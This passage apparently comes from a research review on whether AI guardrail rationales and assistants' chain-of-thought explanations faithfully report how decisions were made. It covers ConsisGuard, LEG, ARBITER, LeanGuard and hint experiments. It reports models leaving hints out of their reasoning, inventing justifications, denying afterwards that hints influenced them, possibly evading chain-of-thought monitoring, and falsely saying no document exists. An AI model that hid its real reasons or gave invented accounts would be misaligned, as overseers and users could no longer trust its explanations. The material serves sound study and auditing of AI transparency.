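Deletion tests are harder to apply to a rationale, because its words aren't part of the request. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, checking whether the rationale applies the policy correctly and whether the decision follows from the rationale.

Research has found that guards trained in the usual way to write rationales sometimes contradict themselves. In under-enforcement, a guard identifies a harm but still answers "safe". For example, it might write that a manager's emails would amount to bullying and then let the request through. In over-enforcement, the guard finds nothing wrong but answers "unsafe". An auditor who sees either contradiction knows that the rationale doesn't account for the decision.

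Wang and colleagues had another model score each path. Grounding measures how well the rationale applies the policy to the text, and entailment measures how well the decision follows from the rationale. The combined score, with a maximum of 10, is

consistency = *λ* × grounding + (1 − *λ*) × entailment

where *λ* sets the weight of grounding. This average can hide a serious contradiction. With equal weights, a guard that describes the bullying perfectly but answers "safe" might score 10 for grounding and 2 for entailment, giving a tolerable 6 overall. A company that uses such scores should therefore look at entailment separately, as Wang and colleagues do when they count contradictions.

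The researchers train their own guard, ConsisGuard, in two stages. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, receives the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and writes a rationale that leads to that verdict. They keep only the examples with high consistency scores and train a smaller model on them.

The other stage works on the guard's internal numbers. The researchers identify the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that matter most for writing the rationale, and those that matter most for choosing the verdict. They add up the average activity of each group to get two lists of numbers, *v*ᵣ for the rationale and *v*ᵧ for the verdict. Training then reduces

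loss = |*v*ᵣ − *v*ᵣ\*|² + |*v*ᵧ − *v*ᵧ\*|² + *η*|(*v*ᵧ − *v*ᵣ) − (*v*ᵧ\* − *v*ᵣ\*)|²

where the starred values come from highly consistent examples and *η* is a weight. The last term keeps the difference between the two lists close to the difference in those examples. The aim is to stop the guard from learning to write good rationales while it decides by some separate route.

The researchers removed one stage at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows the results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version on five public sets of labelled requests.

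| Version | F1 score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.94% | 8.02 |
| Without the teacher's rationales | 75.90% | 9.13 |
| Without the internal alignment | 81.10% | 9.11 |
| Complete ConsisGuard | 81.58% | 9.39 |

The teacher's rationales account for most of the improvement in accuracy, and the internal alignment adds about half a point. However, a guard can write rationales that fit its verdicts better and still be wrong more often. The version without the teacher's rationales and the version without the alignment were almost equally consistent, but their F1 scores differed by more than five points. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the version without the rationales was more consistent than the one without the alignment (8.53 against 8.20) but much less accurate (74.09% against 80.59%). A standard training method based on preferred and rejected answers also produced higher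 consistency than ConsisGuard, with a slightly lower F1 score.

The consistency scores deserve some caution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring model may be biased and that more human checks would help. They also used the scores to select training examples, so the guard learned from the kind of rationale that the scorer rates highly. In addition, the teacher model already had the correct answer when it wrote the rationales, so it was justifying a verdict rather than working one out. A guard trained on those rationales may learn to do the same.

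Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a rationale is faithful. If a guard reacts only to the word "restructuring", as in the earlier example, its rationale can still describe a passage from Brenda's plan as a confidential personnel matter and score 10 for both grounding and entailment.

### Evidence phrases from a small classifier

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built a guard called LEG that explains its decisions by picking out words in the request instead of writing a rationale. Its largest version has 304 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in most guard models. LEG converts the request into one set of internal numbers. One part of the model uses these numbers to classify the whole request as safe or unsafe, and another uses them to label whether each word helps make the request unsafe.

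To train the second part, Islam and Surdeanu needed examples with the unsafe words marked. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, two leading questions about each request: why people considered it safe, and why they considered it unsafe. Each question also asked for the words responsible. One question always rested on a false assumption. If the replies accepted the true assumption and rejected the false one, the researchers kept the words that appeared in both. If a reply accepted the false assumption, they used none of the model's words for that request. This guards against explanations that would justify any verdict the model was given, which is a risk with ConsisGuard's teacher.

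On Aegis 2.0, a public set of labelled requests, the words that LEG chose matched the labels with an F1 score of 79.6%. LIME and SHAP, two general methods for estimating which words influence a trained classifier, scored 31.7% and 45.9%. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG's built-in explanations are more reliable.

But the comparison measures agreement with the words GPT-4o-mini chose, so it tests plausibility. If a classifier did react to the word "restructuring", a method that correctly reported this would score lower, because GPT-4o-mini probably would not have marked that word as unsafe.

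Islam and Surdeanu also ran a masking test, which is better evidence of faithfulness. They hid the words that LEG most confidently called unsafe and then had it judge the requests again. On Aegis 2.0, its F1 score fell from 87.8% to 66.1% with one word hidden, 50.3% with two and 37.8% with three, so LEG clearly depended on the words it named.

On WildGuardMix, another public set, hiding three words lowered the score only from 88.0% to 77.7%. The requests may contain so many signs of harm that three words make little difference, or LEG may rely on something it doesn't name. A sufficiency test would help distinguish these possibilities, because the named words alone would produce a low score if LEG relied mainly on others.

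The masking test can also miss a large loss of confidence, because the F1 score depends only on the guard's final labels. If hiding a word lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.95 to 0.55, a guard with a threshold of 0.5 still outputs "unsafe" and the F1 score doesn't change.

### Evidence phrases from a guard that reasons

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, measured the probability directly. They tested ARBITER, a guard based on Llama 3.1 8B. This is a different system from the role-based filter of the same name. ARBITER writes the strongest argument that a request is harmless, then the strongest argument that it is harmful, and briefly compares the two. It then gives a verdict and lists the exact words that make the request unsafe.

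The underlying model generated examples of this reasoning without access to the correct verdicts, which ConsisGuard's teacher had. Training then weighted the verdict and the evidence phrases ten times as heavily as the reasoning.

For the deletion test, the researchers removed ARBITER's first phrase, then the first two, then the first three and finally all of them, and reran the guard each time. They trained one version on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The table shows the average probability of "unsafe" when training and test examples came from the same dataset.

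| Dataset | Full request | First phrase removed | First three removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Across all nine combinations, removing every cited phrase lowered the probability by 0.44 to 0.81. The phrases therefore affect the verdict, but by widely varying amounts. On WildGuardMix, ARBITER still rated the average request more likely unsafe than safe after every phrase it had cited was removed, so its list must often have been incomplete.

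WildGuardMix also produced the best match between ARBITER's phrases and the labelled words, with an F1 score of 78.1%. The combination with the most plausible explanations therefore had the weakest link between explanations and verdict. This is only one result, but it suggests that a company shouldn't choose a guard by asking reviewers whether its explanations look sensible.

The test covered only harmful requests that ARBITER had correctly flagged. Deleting the cited words from such a request often removes the harm itself, so any competent guard would then rate it less likely to be harmful, even a guard that would have cited different words. Islam and colleagues didn't compare the results with random deletions or measure sufficiency. A stricter comparison would delete the words cited by another guard. If ARBITER's probability fell as far, the phrases it cites would be a good guide to what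 is wrong with a request but weak evidence of how ARBITER itself reaches its verdicts.

The tested requests also left out false alarms, the blocks that staff are most likely to complain about. The ARBITER version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless requests in Aegis 2.0. An average over correct blocks doesn't help an HR investigator who asks why the guard blocked a report that quotes an insult. An administrator could run both deletion tests on her report, which takes only two more runs of the guard. Missed harm is harder to investigate this way, because ARBITER cites no words when it answers "safe".

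An auditor can also read ARBITER's reasoning, but it doesn't always match the verdict. Two people examined 200 examples from Aegis 2.0 and judged that the written comparison supported the final verdict in about 85% of cases and reached the correct conclusion in about 80%. ARBITER's error rates on the whole test set imply that about 86% of its verdicts would be right on a sample like this one, which had equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests. The verdicts therefore seem more accurate than the reasoning before them, which suggests that ARBITER doesn't simply take its verdict from what it has written.

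Software would probably miss this mismatch. Just before the verdict, ARBITER writes one word naming the winning side, and this word matched the verdict in 99.5% of the examples. A program that compared only that word with the verdict would find one contradiction in 200, while the human readers found about 30 cases where the comparison didn't support the verdict.

### Reasoning written only on request

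Writing out all this reasoning is slow, and nobody reads most of it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* describes LR-GUARD, a successor to ARBITER that writes out its reasoning only when someone asks. It reasons in 32 internal slots instead of sentences: eight for the case that the request is harmless, eight for the case that it is harmful and 16 for the comparison. Training makes their contents resemble ARBITER's internal state at the same stages.

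LR-GUARD fills all the slots in one pass. Handling requests one at a time, it took about half a second to produce a verdict with evidence phrases, while ARBITER took almost ten seconds on the same type of processor. LR-GUARD took 2.8 seconds when it also produced the reasoning text.

It is unclear whether LR-GUARD's written explanation describes how it reached its verdict. A separate set of weights generates the explanation after the verdict and doesn't affect it. These weights are trained to reproduce the text that ARBITER would have written about the same request. The researchers report a similarity in meaning of 0.83 to 0.89 between the two texts, where 1 is a perfect match, but this only shows that the explanation reconstructs ARBITER's reasoning well. It explains LR-GUARD's verdict only to the extent that LR-GUARD decides as ARBITER would, and ARBITER's reasoning doesn't always support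 its own verdict.

The slots themselves do influence the decision. The researchers replaced the slots' contents with those from a different request. On average, the probability of the correct verdict rose when the two requests had the same correct verdict, and it generally fell when they had opposite ones.

The published experiment measured only how exchanging the slots affects the verdict, so it doesn't settle whether the explanation describes the slots. The component that writes the explanation receives the request as well as the slots, so it could compose a convincing argument from the request alone. One way to find out would be to exchange the slots and check whether the explanation changes along with the verdict.

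A reconstructed text could still help Brenda's manager understand which part of the policy his request seems to break. But if the company keeps the text for auditors, it should label the text as written after the decision, so nobody mistakes it for a record of how the guard decided.

### Guards that don't reason

Na tested whether reasoning makes a guard more accurate. Na trained two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the same 127,465 conversations, each with correct verdicts and a rationale. One version learned to write the rationale and then the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Both used the same training schedule.

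The F1 score, averaged over harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals, was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. Na repeated each training run three times, and the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. With T5, an older model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02% to 72.97%. Na gives this result less weight because it may reflect how that type of model generates text.

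Na then trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that generates no text. It scored 82.90%, slightly more than two versions of GuardReasoner, a published family of reasoning guards. Those versions, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, scored 82.05% and 82.50%. Because LeanGuard builds on a newer base model, Na claims only that a small classifier is enough for these tests, not that leaving out the reasoning made it better.

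Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. The real difference is probably smaller, because the estimate assumes that a reasoning guard reprocesses the whole request for every token it writes, which modern software avoids. Leaving out the reasoning can still save a lot of time. In measurements by Islam and colleagues, ARBITER took about ten times as long per request as a guard without reasoning.

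LeanGuard also did better at the low false alarm rate that a busy company would want. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless text, it caught 44.8% of harmful text, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1, so adjusting the threshold does little to separate harmful text from harmless text. A near-certain score after a confident rationale is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

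To find out when a reasoning guard reaches its verdict, Na trained a probe to recognise the verdict from the model's activations at the point where the verdict is given. Na then applied the probe to activations from early in the rationale. The probability of "harmful" was about 0.67 at both points. In another test, the guard generated several new rationales for each request, and the majority verdict differed from the original for only 5.08% of requests. Na concludes that the verdict is mostly settled before the rationale begins, and that the rationale then justifies it.

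If this is right, an audit trail made of rationales would mostly record justifications. If a rationale misquoted the company's rule on bullying, for example, a developer might correct the misquotation by retraining the guard on better rationales without changing whatever actually triggered the block. The company could also save money by not generating rationales for routine requests. Na accepts that people may want a readable rationale for an audit and suggests producing one only then, much as LR-GUARD does, but that rationale would have the same weakness as LR-GUARD's text.

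Na's tests don't fully establish the conclusion, though. A guard's verdict could stay the same even if it relies on its reasoning, just as an accountant who adds up a column twice may write different notes but use them each time to reach the same total. An average probability of 0.67 at two points could also hide increases for some requests and decreases for others. A more direct test would be to replace a rationale with one that argues for the opposite verdict and see whether the guard follows it, as researchers have done with the reasoning of general models.

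Some of the other results do fit Na's account. Wang and colleagues found guards that identified a harm in their rationale and then answered "safe", which would be unlikely if the guards took their verdicts from their rationales. Islam and colleagues' results are less clear. On Aegis 2.0, adding ARBITER's two-sided reasoning under ordinary training lowered the F1 score from 83.9% to 77.8%, while combining that reasoning with a new training method raised it to 87.1%. But they didn't test the new method without reasoning, so the improvement may have come entirely from the training.

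The kind of decision probably matters too. Deciding whether a message is abusive usually takes a single judgement. Na expects reasoning to be more useful for policies with several steps, rules that interact, or decisions that require looking something up. Permission decisions often have these features, and Jing and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B made more mistakes on them when it answered without reasoning. A company could therefore use a fast classifier for abusive text and a reasoning model to decide whether Leah's delegation covers a refund. The rationale might also be more faithful for the refund decision, since the model seems to need its reasoning to get the answer right, but the company would have to test this.

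A guard model that doesn't generate reasoning can still provide an explanation. LEG outputs its evidence in the same pass as its verdict, and a tester can run deletion tests on any classifier that returns a score. With LeanGuard, for example, an administrator could remove one phrase at a time from a blocked request and see which removal lowers the score most.

### Whether the assistant uses the explanation

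Some guards send their explanations to the assistant so that it can correct itself. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied guards that predict the effects of an AI agent's proposed actions. For example, Brenda might ask her assistant to share only her goals with her manager, and the assistant might be about to share a whole folder. The guard could predict that this would expose a colleague's payroll file, and the assistant could then share only the document containing her goals.

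Zhao and colleagues compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could use predictions as advice, and agents whose actions the guard could block until they passed. The table shows, on a scale of 0 to 100, how well four models followed the safety rules in a set of digital office tasks.

| Model | No prediction | Advice | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
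| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Advice made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe. Blocking made all four safer, but three completed less of their work, and the agents used more than six times as many tokens as they did without predictions. In simulated household tasks, even blocking had mixed effects on safety.

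In the office tasks, agents that consulted a prediction changed their action about 90% of the time, but safety improved in at most 20% of cases by the researchers' measure. A log that recorded only how often agents changed their action after a warning would make the guard look far more useful than it was.

The researchers then corrupted the predictions in five controlled ways. The safety gains could still persist, so at least part of the benefit didn't depend on the predictions' content. The agent may simply reconsider when it receives any warning. Even when the researchers confirmed in an isolated test environment that the prediction for an action was accurate, some agents broke a safety rule later in the task.

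This is a different kind of faithfulness from the one the deletion tests measure, because it depends on whether the assistant uses an explanation, not on whether the explanation reports what produced the guard's decision. If incidents fall after a company starts sending the guard's explanations to its assistant, that doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, or that their content made the difference. The company could test whether the content matters by returning some blocked actions with the real explanation and others with an explanation from an unrelated case. If the assistant corrects itself equally well in both groups, a fixed warning would work as well and cost less.

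## Whether the assistant's own account of its reasoning is faithful

When Brenda asks "Why did you refuse?", the assistant usually writes the reply, not the guardrail that stopped her request. The assistant may lack the information to answer correctly, or it may have it and still write something else.

### Filters the assistant never saw

Suppose the retrieval filter has removed the restructuring plan, and Brenda asks whether the company has one. The model gets the same input as it would at a company with no plan, so it is equally likely to write any given reply in both cases:

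*P*(reply | plan withheld) = *P*(reply | no plan exists)

If the assistant would write "There is no restructuring plan" in 30% of conversations at a company without one, it would also write this in 30% of conversations at Brenda's company, where it is false. This keeps the plan secret, but the assistant can't explain what happened. This conclusion is an inference from the design, and it assumes that the filter leaves no trace in the model's input, such as a note that it removed four passages. Nobody seems to have measured how often such false denials occur in a working assistant.

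The nearest measurement comes from *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), which tests a new search method. The researchers deleted the passages needed to answer 400 questions in each of three datasets. With the new method, the system declined to answer 82.8% of the questions on average and answered 8.3% incorrectly. With a standard method, the figures were 76.7% and 12.8%. The system answered the rest correctly with both methods. A model that never receives a passage can't tell whether it was deleted, as in this test, or withheld for lack of permission. The results don't show how many of the refusals claimed that no answer existed.

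*PAGE-RAG* (2026) describes a system that refuses to answer when the retrieved evidence is insufficient, and suggests that the same refusal could later support access limits. The refusal would then have the same drawback for users as the vague message discussed earlier.

Other guardrails can leave the assistant equally uninformed. If an input check rejects Brenda's request before it reaches the model, the model may have no record of the request when she asks about it. If an output check replaces an answer with a standard refusal, the application may store that refusal as the assistant's own reply, and the model would then have to explain a decision it didn't make.

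A reason taken from a decision record avoids this problem. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a gate checks the user's role and, for some documents about a particular person, whether the user is assigned to that person. It returns "permit" or "deny" along with the rule that decided it. Unless the rule is secret, an application could show it to Brenda without asking the model to explain anything. The gate stops at the first failed check, so the reason may be incomplete. If Brenda had the wrong role and lacked an assignment, correcting her role would only lead to another refusal.

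### Adding a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

The assistant's account is more likely to be right when the model itself makes the decision, for example when its input contains Brenda's role and the access rules. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. The hint experiment tests whether the chain of thought mentions something that changed the answer.

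A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, and the model chooses A. The researcher then repeats the question with an added cue, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in anatomy believes the answer is C." If the model now chooses C, the cue probably changed its answer. If the reasoning defends C with facts about anatomy and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that helped to produce the answer. The result is usually a rate:

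faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all answers that changed to the suggested option

Answers that didn't change are left out because a cue with no effect doesn't belong in the explanation.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues established a method for testing whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the answers but didn't appear in the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

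In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 freely downloadable (open-weight) models and 498 questions. Each question had six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The five kinds that added text led the models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relationship with model size.

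DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the earlier study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, an updated model or different standards among the judges may explain the difference. Young also counted every switch to the suggested answer as an effect of the hint, although a few models may have switched by chance. Chen and colleagues corrected for chance switches.

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on* describes a replication with 30 models, some from 2026. A person designed the replication, and an automated system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran it. Anthropic had written that its recent models used hints too rarely for hint-based tests to be useful, but every model in the replication followed some wrong hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and seldom mentioned them. However, OpenAI and several other companies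 now publish only a summary of their models' reasoning, so the summary may have omitted a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

### The reasoning and the answer the user sees

Brenda normally sees only the assistant's answer, which may leave out much of the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "metadata". In the 10,506 cases where the answer followed a wrong hint, such words appeared in both texts 32.4% of the time, only in the reasoning 55.4%, only in the answer 0.5% and in neither 11.8%. An auditor who read only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

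The search probably overstates the gap somewhat, because the reasoning is much longer than the answer and so is more likely to contain a word on the list by chance. For the hint about an earlier answer, the list included "consistent", which a model could easily write for other reasons.

Many of the answers also contained no explanation. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers, often because the answer was just a letter. Such an answer leaves the user uninformed but doesn't give a false reason.

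Models sometimes justified an answer with an argument that was absent from their reasoning. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported option B, but a hint pointed to D. In its visible answer, the model defended D with an argument about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. Young examined a little over 60 cases by hand, enough to show that models invent justifications but not to show how often.

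None of these answers responded to a user's request for a reason. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, came closer to that situation by asking 11 models after each answer whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but when asked, the models reported noticing it in 99.4% of the trials. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out.

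That conclusion is too strong, because the 20.7% includes trials in which the hint had no apparent effect. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for "gross domestic product" and didn't mention a tag that marked another option as verified. The tag didn't produce the answer, so leaving it out didn't make the explanation unfaithful. Mehta's counts imply that models not instructed to report the hint failed to mention it 3,008 times, but chose the suggested answer in only 382 of these cases.

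Mehta classifies 317 of the 382 as cases where the model denied the hint afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.4%, unless the models agreed that they had noticed the hint but denied that it had influenced them. If so, asking an assistant why it decided something may often produce a false denial. But some of the denials could be true, since Mehta didn't test what the models would have answered without the hints.

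Mehta also tried telling the models to check for hints and report them. Every response in the main experiment was then counted as mentioning the hint, but so were 68.2% of responses to 220 questions that contained no hint. Both figures may be too high, because the software counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice", including a response like "I notice no hints here". In a separate test, the instruction reduced the share of correct answers from 43.6% to 27.7% and increased the share that gave the suggested wrong answer from 29.5% to 53.2%. A company that tells its assistant to disclose every restriction should therefore check whether it starts reporting restrictions that don't exist, and whether its other answers get worse.

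### Why the rates depend on the scorer

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 responses in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Passing the remaining responses to a panel of three models raised the figure to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge every response gave 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods for each kind of hint.

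| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose C in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag lists C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed C | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The largest gap comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. Suppose a model writes, "The professor favours C. Let me check the anatomy," and then argues for C on medical grounds. A pattern search finds the mention of the professor and counts the reasoning as faithful. A stricter judge may count it as unfaithful because the model presents the medical argument as its reason. For the professor hint, only the pattern search counted the reasoning as faithful in 883 cases, and only the judge did in two.

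The choice of method also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when scored with patterns and the panel, but seventh when scored by Claude Sonnet 4. The published scores contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that relative rankings remain stable across the two methods. In the replication with 30 models, an older and a newer Claude model judged the same DeepSeek-R1 texts, and the older one rated much less of the reasoning as faithful. A company therefore can't choose the more faithful of two assistants by comparing faithfulness rates from separate studies.

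### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

Researchers also disagree about what an omission proves. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of how a model works, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique did so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that omitting a hint doesn't by itself make reasoning unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a list of steps. A chain of thought can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly.

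Young cites a related argument that Von Arx and colleagues made in 2025 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They argued that reasoning text can be informative even when it is unfaithful. For example, an assistant's reasoning might not mention the phrase that persuaded it to help Brenda's manager, but still set out a plan to make Brenda resign. A monitor that read the plan could stop the emails without identifying what had prompted them.

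*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint the model never mentions may still tip it towards one of several plausible steps, so that every sentence of its reasoning looks reasonable. The essay argues that such nudges can produce some harmful behaviour but wouldn't let a model carry out a complex scheme unnoticed. This limit is less reassuring for access decisions, where a single biased choice between "permit" and "deny" is enough to leak a file.

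Reasoning may also be becoming less useful for monitoring. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests that told them to do so.

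Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a measure that needs no hints. They identify which earlier steps logically support each new step, then estimate how much the model's prediction of that step also depends on other earlier steps:

unfaithful share = dependence on steps that don't support the new one / total dependence on earlier steps

The share rises if a model's conclusion about a refund depends heavily on an earlier remark about the customer's nationality that doesn't logically support the conclusion. This can reveal a hidden connection within the reasoning, but the calculation takes the original request as given, so it could miss the direct influence of a role or planted cue in that request. A company would still need to run an experiment that changes the cue.

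### From exam questions to access decisions

Experiments that add hints to exam questions show that a model can base a decision on something its explanation leaves out. The percentages from these experiments don't apply to an enterprise assistant, because the questions had four options and the hints mostly pointed to wrong answers. A user's role, by contrast, is legitimate information that the company wants the assistant to use, and the assistant may readily cite it, for example by saying "Your role doesn't include HR documents."

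In the replication with 30 models, however, every model acknowledged hints less often when they were correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. The median gap was still 19 points after the researchers excluded questions that the models sometimes answered correctly without help. An accurate role or access rule resembles a correct hint, so an assistant might leave it out of its explanation more often than Young's overall rate suggests. Only a test on access decisions can determine which of the two opposing effects is stronger.

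*TRAP* (2026) tests whether assistants protect private data while completing tasks. It adds a statement to a request saying that the user is either "the HR manager who has full access to all HR documents" or a general employee without access to them. To test whether an assistant's explanations are faithful, a researcher could give it an invented restructuring plan and ask the same question with each statement. If the assistant answers the manager and refuses the employee, the role probably caused the refusal. The researcher would then check whether the assistant mentions the role in its reasoning, its visible answer and its reply to "Why did you refuse?"

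The test should also include refusals with other causes, since the assistant might attribute every refusal to the user's role. The table gives four cases and the most the assistant could correctly say in each, assuming nothing about the plan is secret and the application doesn't report its guardrails' actions to the assistant.

| What happened | Correct reply to "why?" |
|---|---|
| No plan exists | It found no plan, but there may be one it can't access |
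| A filter removed the plan | The same, because the model's input is the same |
| The model refused because of the user's role | The role doesn't permit access |
| An output check replaced the answer | It doesn't know why the refusal appeared |

For each reply, the researcher would compare the stated reason with the decision record. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, scores access-rule refusals separately from "I don't know" answers. A company should keep that distinction and add a category for false claims that no document exists. The test should also include requests that the assistant ought to fulfil, to check whether it invents restrictions when a user asks about them.

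The researcher has to repeat each request without changing the role, because some answers change by chance. Suppose 400 of 1,000 requests switch from an answer to a refusal when the role changes, but 50 switch when the researcher repeats the request with the same role. About 350 of the 400 refusals are then due to the role, so an assistant that always explained itself correctly would cite the role in about 87.5% of them. The researcher would compare the assistant's score with 87.5%, not 100%. The researcher would also have people check a sample of the replies, since the choice of automatic scorer could change the result by more than the 12.5 points due to chance.
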